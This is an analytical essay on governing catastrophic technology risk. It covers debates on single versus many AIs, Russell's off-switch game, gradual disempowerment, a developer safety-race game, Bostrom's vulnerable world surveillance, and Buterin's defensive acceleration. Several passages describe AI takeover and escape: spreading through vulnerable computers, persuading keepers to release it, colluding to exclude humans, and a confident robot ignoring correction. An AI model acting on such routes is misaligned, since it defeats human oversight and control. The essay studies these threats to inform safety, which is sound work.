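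Yudkowsky thought that this depended on the technology, and distinguished three cases:

| How the technology advances | If developers keep secrets | If developers share |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Fairly steeply | One pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| In sudden jumps | One can dominate | One may still dominate after its next discovery |

Expectations can decide the outcome only when a technology advances fairly steeply. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would advance this way but that AI would advance in jumps. Hanson wanted a strong argument before accepting that AI was so unusual. He conceded that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and that if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his side.

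Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about values. Hanson expected future beings to want different things, as people today differ from their ancestors. For example, a mind with many recent copies might be only mildly upset at dying, and he did not find that terrible. He returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He suspected that they regarded value changes in non-AI descendants as minor. But if small changes destroy nearly all value, the ordinary drift of human culture over thousands of years should also be alarming. Yudkowsky's side can answer that people's descendants would still have human brains, and a machine would not.

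### Civilisation as the superintelligence

In their paper on nanotechnology risks, Peterson and colleagues also argue against building a single AI to run the world.

1. Civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it can solve far more problems than any person can.
2. It has no single goal, and serves many people who want different things.
3. People trade voluntarily only when they expect to gain, so voluntary exchange tends to bring changes that help somebody and harm nobody.
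4. Anyone able to give the first superhuman AI a safe goal could instead stop it from taking over alone.
5. Therefore people should add many AIs to civilisation, serving different owners, rather than replace it with one.

The paper supports its first claim with a thought experiment in which something in a box receives problems through a window and is rewarded for solving them. Algae and fish will turn light into food but solve few other problems. A person will solve many more, and an industrial society even more. By this measure, large companies and governments are superintelligences that people already live with.

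The comparison with companies is only partly convincing. A company consists of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. It also works at human speed on many tasks, as the paper acknowledges. States have fought two world wars, so existing superintelligences have not been reliably safe either.

Voluntary exchange can also harm outsiders, such as the neighbours who breathe a factory's smoke. Peterson and colleagues say only that civilisation moves imperfectly in a good direction, and they rely on laws and customs to keep improving it. A trade that harms nobody may still do nothing for a person who has nothing to sell.

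The paper's case for avoiding a single goal is stronger. A designer who has to choose the goal for everyone must first settle moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, probably under time pressure. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, the paper argues that political thought improved when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. In its account, the writers of the American constitution aimed to prevent tyranny rather than to design the best possible society. The paper also quotes a similar hope from Sam Altman, one of the founders of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that he thought many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor.

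The first three steps fit a world in which AI improves gradually and many parties have it. But Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap by one AI is more likely and more dangerous. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that people could prevent such an AI from taking over.

### Does shaping one AI let you stop the others?

A team that can give its AI a safe goal could probably also give it a modest one. Telling an AI to answer medical questions and not seek power is much easier than telling it how the whole future should go. So the argument works as advice to the leading team.

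But a developer's control over its own AI does not extend to anyone else's. A careful company that releases a modest system in March cannot stop a careless rival from releasing an ambitious one in June. If AI advances in jumps, sharing the technology in March may not help either, because the rival can make the next discovery in secret.

Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on whether they can restrain one another. Suppose that five teams each have a 90 per cent chance of building a safe AI, independently of the others. If a single unsafe AI can take over, all five teams must succeed. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the world would be better off with one team. If any three safe AIs can restrain the other two, the chance of a good result rises to 99 per cent. It falls to about 94 per cent if all the teams use the same training method and that method has a 5 per cent chance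 of making every AI unsafe.

Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure computers would do much to restrain AIs, because an AI has to break into other people's machines to spread. A mathematical proof that a program can't be broken into holds however clever the attacker is. They cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and withstood an expert team's attempts to break in.

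Persuading everyone to use such systems would be difficult. According to the paper itself, a security measure that costs even 3 per cent more is very unlikely to spread widely, and an AI could still move to the most vulnerable computers. The proofs also hold only if the hardware works as described. Bostrom added that an AI might talk its keepers into releasing it, which Peterson and colleagues thought implausible but did not rule out.

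### Russell's machines that don't know what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the basic mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective, however many machines there are. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them mainly from how people behave.

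Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a household robot is considering whether to cut down a tree. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would like this, which is worth 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, which is worth −10. Cutting the tree down without asking is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6 on average, because the robot gets the 10 points if she wants the tree gone and loses nothing if she stops it.

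Whether the robot should ask first depends on how often its owner is wrong and how uncertain the robot is. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e* points, so the robot should stop asking once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A robot that is 99 per cent sure she wants the tree cut down expects 9.8 points from acting at once and 9.7 from asking an owner who errs 2 per cent of the time, so it would cut down the tree without asking.

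That is fine if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that misunderstands human preferences may be confidently wrong, and will then ignore the person trying to correct it. Carey (2017) developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Russell's approach avoids having to write down human values, but the designers still have to specify correctly how the machine learns them.

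Yudkowsky had also given up on writing values down directly. He wanted an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and he hoped that rival teams with different politics could agree on this aim. The main difference is that Russell expects people to keep correcting the machine while it works.

Russell's principles leave open how many machines there should be and whose preferences each should serve. A machine that served only its owner might delay a stranger's flight to free the owner's evening, while one that served everyone equally might leave its owner without dinner to go and help with a famine. Many machines serving different owners would still need laws to govern how they deal with one another, and a single machine serving everyone would need a way to weigh the preferences of people who disagree.

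### Can AIs coexist without agreed values?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that such disagreements will ever end. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they criticise the assumption that reasonable people would converge on a single set of moral beliefs if they talked for long enough. If people would not converge, the search for the correct values to put into every AI would never end. An AI that imposes one group's values may also provoke resistance from everyone else.

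Instead they want AI to behave in ways that suit the setting, as people do. A joke that works in a comedy club may be cruel at a funeral, and nobody needs a complete moral theory to know the difference. They propose four principles:

- An AI should take account of the situation in which it is acting.
- Communities should be able to adapt it to their own norms.
- It should keep changing as those norms change.
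- Several overlapping authorities should govern it, as in Ostrom's polycentric systems.

The aim is to manage conflict rather than remove it. One precedent is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which let Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists coexist in the Holy Roman Empire without agreeing on doctrine. The precedent also shows the limits of the idea, since the settlement followed thirty years of war that killed millions of people, and the rulers accepted it partly because none of them could win.

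AIs with different values could coexist in a similar way if none could defeat the rest. The four principles give little guidance on what to do if one AI becomes strong enough to stop compromising. Local norms are also a poor guide to dangers that cross borders. A community can set its own rules about jokes, but if it lets its AI help design a pathogen, other communities bear the consequences, so some rules would have to apply everywhere.

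### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AIs might leave people powerless even if they never break a law. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. If AIs do most of the work, pay for most of the government and fight most of the wars, this pressure weakens.

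The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI would have more money for lobbying, and governments that taxed AI rather than wages would have less reason to resist them. AIs would also write more of the news and entertainment that shape what people ask of their governments. Each step might look sensible, because a company or country that refused to use AI would lose to one that did. The paper warns that people could permanently lose their influence without anyone having planned it.

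Some evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments can often fund themselves without taxing most citizens, and many of them allow little democracy, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. In an older case, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors did the work more cheaply.

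Unlike horses, which could not own the tractors that replaced them, people could own AIs. Peterson and colleagues accept that people benefit from civilisation only while they have skills or capital to offer in exchange, and they expect human skills to lose most of their value. They recommend what Drexler called Inheritance Day, on which every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. A trust would hold most of each share and release it slowly, so that nobody could waste it all at once.

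A small share of a huge economy could be plenty for people. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell to 1 per cent, they would have ten times as much as the whole economy produces today. But AIs might outbid people for land and energy, which do not grow a thousandfold, and people could be wealthy without having political influence.

Ownership also depends on the law. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected future beings to respect old property rights in things like land and sunlight because this would help them keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky feared that AIs able to inspect one another's programs could easily agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson's argument is strongest if AIs can't easily tell which owners they could rob without starting a wider fight, but they could easily tell if every human owner were weak and every AI owner strong.

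The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a different reason for hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If people have AIs that are as capable as anyone else's and really serve them, they can copy whatever strategy others use to gain influence. A group that starts with 30 per cent of the world's resources could then keep roughly 30 per cent. Christiano examined many ways this might fail. For example, people need food, clean air and physical safety, while a rival made of software does not, and a safe AI may cost more to run than an unsafe one.

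Defenders of many AIs can add that a gradual loss, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to notice it and vote for a remedy. This advantage helps only if voters act while governments still depend on them, and if a country that slows down does not fall behind the others.

### A game between two AI developers

A simple game shows why developers might cut safety even when both would regret it. Two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100. If only one cuts safety, it gets there faster and has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Otherwise each has an even chance. Each developer that cuts safety also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the payoff for both by 20 on average.

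| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by cutting safety and 50 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A gets 10 by cutting it too and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut safety and get 10 each, although both could have had 50. This can happen even if neither is reckless or malicious, because each gains 30 from a better chance of winning and suffers only 20 of the harm it causes, while the other 20 falls on its rival.

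Several rules would make care the better choice, but each needs somebody or something to back it up.

| Rule | When it works in this game | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fine for cutting safety | The fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 10 | Inspectors, and someone who can collect the fine |
| Compensation for the rival's losses | Always | A court, and a developer that can still pay after a disaster |
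| A share of the prize for the loser | The winner hands over more than a sixth | A contract that the winner cannot break |
| A threat to stop being careful if the other cuts safety | The chance of another round is at least 20 per cent | A way to see what the other did |

Detection matters more than the size of the fine. A fine of just over 20 is enough if inspectors catch half of all violations, but it must exceed 200 if they catch only one in twenty. That is twice the value of the prize, and few developers could pay it. The threat to stop being careful does not work in the case that worried Yudkowsky most, where the first winner takes everything and there is no second round.

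Of these rules, sharing the prize costs the least to enforce, because it needs no inspectors. Hanson listed shared ownership among the things that make rivals more tolerant of one another's success. But sharing works only on developers who believe in the danger. One that expects no disaster thinks it will gain 30 by cutting safety and lose nothing. It would prefer to cut safety unless the two developers split the prize equally, which would make it indifferent. A fine can still restrain it if the expected penalty is more than 30.

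Merging the two developers would also remove the temptation to cut safety, since a single developer has no competitor and would bear all the harm itself. It would be careful if it judged the danger correctly, but if it wrongly thought that cutting safety was harmless and saved money, it would still do so, and there would be no rival working more carefully.

Two developers in one country can rely on its courts to enforce a fine or a contract. Developers in rival countries would need their governments to agree on inspections and on penalties they could impose on each other. An enforcer strong enough to bind every government permanently would be close to a singleton, but a treaty between two governments that can each punish the other would not.

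## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the case for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that a civilisation facing a weapon that anyone could make at home might survive only by watching everyone all the time. Fines and inspections would do little against such a weapon, though they might restrain two AI developers, because governments know who the developers are and where they work.

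Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wisdom. LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on an online forum, finds an early version of the idea in a speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

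### If anyone could make a nuclear bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough to make one.

In this version of history, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

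After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to remove the materials by banning glass and seizing batteries, but pieces of glass would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids and the threat of execution on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

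### What the hypothesis says

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
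- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where national security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require human extinction.

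Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | Why disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger |
| 1 | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | A few of the many people who could cause destruction want to |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Powerful governments gain by attacking |
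| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage because it pays |

Experts can miss a danger, as they did before an American bomb test in 1954. Scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nine years before the test, physicists had relied on another calculation, which was correct, to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

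Whether a widely available weapon counts as a black ball depends on how powerful it is and how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a sufficiently deadly pathogen, one successful team could kill billions with a single release.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

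A society could respond by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively or strengthening global governance. Bostrom thinks restricting technology and changing motives would help only a little.

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Slowing particular lines of research is more sensible. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective technologies, an approach that Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration takes further. These measures gain time, but they cannot solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage over defenders even when both have the best possible technology.

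Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk of type 1 by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. Suppose it could let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all 8.3 billion, a range of about 3.9 tenfold steps, with each step equally likely. With half as many attackers, each must kill twice as many people to cause the same total harm, and a doubling is only about 0.3 of a step, or 8 per cent of the range.

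Secrecy fails when other scientists can rediscover the idea, control of materials fails when the ingredients are widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. The remaining option is policing that can stop plotters before they attack. Such policing would not stop a government from launching a first strike, so the type 2 dangers require an institution that can make states cooperate. A pathogen that anyone could make might require both, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

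### A camera around every neck

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse the system.

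In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip and vote, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten want an investigation. This would spread a little of the power, although someone would still control the software that selects the clips.

Bostrom says that if the cost of the system fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The figure is widely repeated, but it is not an estimate of what the system would cost. At that price, monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks savings on crime, courts and prisons could plausibly outweigh this.

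False alarms would be a heavy burden. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have to review about 23 million clips a day. If each officer reviewed 50 clips a day, this would take more than 450,000 officers. Mistaken arrests are worse, but Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,300 plotters and 830,000 innocent prisoners. To keep to that ratio, the system would still have to clear 9,999 of every 10,000 innocent people.

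He also argues for thinking about such a system early, because it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days or even hours. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on.

### What he does and does not recommend

Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason grows with the probability of the hypothesis. He also mentions serious reasons against them, such as that they could help despots and remove competition between governments, but he does not weigh the two sides or recommend building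 the Panopticon.

Bostrom has narrow powers in mind. Governments would need to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, but they would not need to cooperate on other matters. However, his argument doesn't require these powers to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone would be enough.

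Bostrom suggests starting with measures aimed at particular dangers. Governments could tighten background checks in certain laboratories, track important equipment and strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. These measures are compatible with the distributed view, which accepts shared rules. Bostrom warns, however, that they would protect against only some black balls.

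### How much would defence have to stop?

Suppose that *N* = 1,000 people each have a probability *p* = 0.001 of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The earlier formula for independent actors, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, puts the yearly risk at about 63 per cent. A society can lower this by reducing the number of people with the capability, or by making their attempts fail. If defences stop a share *d* of attempts, the risk becomes

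1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ᴺ

The table keeps *p* at 0.001.

| People with the capability | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Stopping nine attempts in ten reduces the risk as much as taking the capability away from nine people in ten. But if the technology spreads to ten times as many people, the share of attempts that get past defences must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

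Police who arrest a plotter are one such defence, and a vaccine that arrives in time is another. The formula counts both equally, so a society that can make attacks fail needs less surveillance. As with backup generators, a shared weakness can undo much of the benefit of having several defences. If there are 1,000 capable people and the defences together stop 99 per cent of attempts, a 5 per cent yearly chance that all the defences fail at once raises the risk from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

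The formula counts any successful attack as a catastrophe, which suits a pathogen better than a bomb. If 8,300 people each tried to destroy a city, and each bomb killed 500,000, about four billion people would die without any defence. If police or other defences stopped 90 per cent of the attempts, about 415 million would die. That would be the worst disaster in history, but only a third of the death toll in Bostrom's definition. Imperfect, scattered defences are therefore far more useful against weapons that do limited damage each time than against one that needs to work only once.

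### Collapse without a black ball

A civilisation might also collapse without anyone inventing a black ball or intending harm. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring them down becomes almost certain.

The same arithmetic applies to components as to attackers. An old-fashioned farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and draught animals. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year and the farm could not do without any of them, the farm would have about a 3 per cent chance of failing that year. A modern farm may rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. With 30 such dependencies, each as reliable as those of the older farm, its chance of failing would be 26 per cent.

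Manheim sets out three conditions that must all hold for ordinary failures to turn into a general collapse. First, people cannot go back to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have left. Second, failures are rare enough that people build very complex systems before they discover the weaknesses. Third, the failures spread from one system to the next or have a common cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

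He expects companies to spend too little on prevention, because part of the damage from a company's collapse falls on others. Moderate spending may even increase the danger, because it prevents the small, frequent failures that would have revealed a weakness, so the eventual failure happens in a larger and more connected system.

Preventive policing offers no protection here, and the Panopticon would add another system that must not fail. If constant monitoring were all that kept people alive, an outage as long as Microsoft's in November 2026 would leave them unprotected for a day, and attackers could wait for one.

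Manheim gives good reasons to look for hidden fragility, but no measurements showing that it must keep growing. Fukushima and the recent software failures show that experts overlook shared dependencies. But famine kills a much smaller share of people than it did a century ago, partly because a region with a failed harvest can import food. Trade makes local shocks less deadly, even if it leaves more people exposed to a worldwide one. Manheim acknowledges that engineers have deliberately made computer networks robust, and that his hypothesis would be wrong if new technologies came to favour resilience or if weaknesses became easy to find.

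### A friendly world and surveillance with guarantees

The opposite of a vulnerable world is a friendly one. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, defines this as a world where people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay weak. A world could be friendly because no weapon that destructive is possible, or because defences keep pace. Fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws, for example, make fire much less dangerous in a city.

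Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, but has come to doubt it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one, but magnesium burns in carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to produce some oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set fire to much of the planet. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly.

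His example answers the objection that if disaster were easy to cause, natural processes would have caused it by now. Those processes produce combinations at random, while a chemist who understands the combinations can go straight to the dangerous ones. But the example shows only that such dangers are possible, not how likely they are on Earth.

Nielsen also asks whether people could design *provably beneficial surveillance*, which would detect catastrophic threats while preserving liberty, privacy and most scientific research. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. The nanotechnology writers' idea of confined monitoring had a similar aim. Nielsen is hopeful because most past surveillance had little outside oversight or competition, and was rarely divided among bodies with different motives. He also notes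 that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to have done relatively little harm.

Apple is a poor model for a system that has to cover everyone, because its customers can buy another phone and it cannot arrest the judges and journalists who hold it to account. Designers can prove mathematically that a program releases only recordings that meet a certain rule, but not that the rule is fair or that the next government will keep using the program. Nielsen describes a goal for designers and leaves the design for later work.

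### Who gets to decide?

In *Democratising Risk*, the existential risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to how proposals like this one come about. They argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group dominates the study of human extinction, and that its moral assumptions shape which dangers it takes seriously and which remedies it accepts. People will disagree strongly about whether universal surveillance is desirable, so experts should not assume on everyone's behalf that the risk of an authoritarian takeover is worth running.

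Cremer and Kemp reject the idea that Bostrom's paper is a harmless thought experiment. Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted its ideas in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. In a later version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), they warn that the field has a high "response risk", meaning that its remedies could do more harm than good.

The objection that Bostrom relies on contested moral values is weaker here than against some of his other work, because people do not need unusual beliefs about the distant future to want to prevent a billion deaths. The objection that he relies on contested facts is stronger, since nobody knows how likely a black ball is and the case for exceptional powers depends heavily on that probability.

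Cremer and Kemp also think that writers on these risks dismiss bans on dangerous technologies too easily. Their example is a 1976 treaty against changing the environment for military purposes, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. It is a limited precedent, because rainmaking had never proved a very effective weapon, so governments gave up little.

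Their own remedy is to let a much wider range of people decide which risks to take. This would make hasty or self-serving proposals less likely to succeed, but it would not remove the danger of a permanent mistake, since a frightened majority could vote for a system that later majorities could not switch off.

### Tyranny that nobody can end

The economist Bryan Caplan examined that danger in a 2008 chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Past totalitarian governments eventually fell or softened. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and less extreme leaders took over after Stalin and Mao died. People in eastern Europe could see that life was better in the West. Caplan feared that new technology could remove these weaknesses by prolonging a dictator's life or identifying disloyal officials. He also worried, as Bostrom did about singletons, that a world government would have no foreign rivals.

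Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are personal judgements, but they show that he worried much more about surveillance under a single government than in many separate countries. Bostrom's remedy for an easily made pathogen comes close to the combination Caplan feared, because it requires effective surveillance in every country and an institution able to enforce it.

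The historical evidence on whether police states last is mixed. East Germany employed about 90,000 full-time secret police for 16 million people, and its government still collapsed in 1989. But its citizens watched West German television, and the Soviet Union declined to send troops. North Korea is far more isolated, and one family has ruled it for three generations. Automated monitoring would also need fewer officers, leaving fewer people who might refuse orders.

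The choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Suppose black balls have a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilisation this century, and worldwide surveillance would prevent four-fifths of that risk, or 8 percentage points. If surveillance also carried a 5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, it would be worth having if tyranny were as bad as devastation, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. Caplan's side can argue that tyranny would be much worse, because people can rebuild after a devastating war, while a permanent tyranny by definition never ends.

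Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in panic. He would also require several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate. That would help as long as they stayed independent, but a government with access to everyone's private life would have unusual means of pressuring them.

### What could show which kind of world this is?

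No experiment could settle whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because it covers every technology people might ever invent. As Nielsen points out, even if a cheap weapon ended civilisation, that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

The absence of a black ball so far is weak evidence against a vulnerable world. If a vulnerable and a friendly world are equally likely at the start, and a vulnerable one has a 10 per cent chance per decade of producing a black ball, then eight decades without one lower the probability of a vulnerable world from 50 to 30 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the danger was already present in those decades. If it lies in some part of biology that nobody understands yet, past safety provides no reassurance.

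Researchers can learn more by studying particular technologies. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The case shows that some groups want to kill on a mass scale, and that doing so was still difficult for them. Trials in which people with ordinary training attempt the hard steps with harmless materials could show whether making biological weapons is becoming easier. Exercises that measure how quickly health authorities detect a simulated outbreak and produce a treatment could show whether defence is improving as fast.

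Manheim's hypothesis is easier to test. Operators could switch off a satellite navigation service or a large data centre for a planned hour and record what else stopped working. If the list grew and repairs took longer each year, his argument would be more convincing.

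## Defensive acceleration: Buterin's programme for decentralised defence

Bostrom turned to policing because he doubted that defences could keep up with a weapon that anyone could make. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, thinks the world invests too little in defences. He calls his programme *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

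Buterin introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology had brought enormous benefits and that delay was harmful. But he argued that some technologies do far more good than others, and that the pursuit of profit will not reliably select the better ones. He had asked people online whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he named, although his respondents may not be typical of the public.

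### What the four words rule out

| Word | What it asks for | An example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Differential | Speeding up some technologies more than others | Accelerating everything equally |
| Defensive | Helping people protect themselves more than it helps attackers | Cheap attack drones, even if anyone can build them |
| Decentralised | Protection that gives no extra power to a central authority | Bostrom's monitoring of everyone |
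| Democratic | Letting the public examine a technology and influence its use | A vaccine whose maker keeps the design secret |

Buterin treats "decentralised" and "democratic" largely as one requirement. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he describes what goes wrong when people drop part of the programme. If they spread technology widely but ignore defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by offering protection. If they defend themselves through a central authority, the authority may be the source of the danger. His examples come from COVID-19, including the WHO's slowness to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. If they try to stop progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons.

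### Does easy defence make people freer?

Buterin argues that free institutions do best where defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where many people long lived beyond the reach of lowland states. He expects places where attack is easy to go through a period of general conflict and then be ruled by the strongest.

He contrasts both with the castles of medieval lords, which are a problem for a simple version of the argument. Castles defended well, but few people could afford one, and they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from their rivals. Who owns the defences matters as much as how strong they are. Afghanistan's mountains have not made it a liberal democracy either, and good defences can protect a dictator from foreign armies that might remove him. Easy defence makes conquest less likely, but people also need protection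 from their own rulers.

### Four defences without a central operator

Solar panels and batteries are an example of physical defence. A clinic that has them can keep its vaccines cold when the grid fails, and an attacker would have to disable thousands of such buildings one at a time. However, many systems shut down in a power cut unless the owner has paid for equipment that lets them run separately from the grid. If one manufacturer can control its customers' systems over the internet, a flaw in its software could also turn off many systems at once.

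*Clean indoor air* protects against airborne diseases. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filters and ventilation already slow the virus, pocket testers detect it, and about 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when a test is positive. As an illustration, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut the infections they pass on by 60 per cent, the figure falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Without clean air, the same precautions would leave it at 1.92.

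Partial adoption of clean air can therefore be enough, whereas smallpox eradication required every country to succeed. Filters also work against a virus that nobody has identified. Escombe and colleagues (2009) tested a related method, ultraviolet light, by piping air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35 per cent of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. This is good evidence for one disease in one building, but it does not show how much clean air would slow a pandemic across a city.

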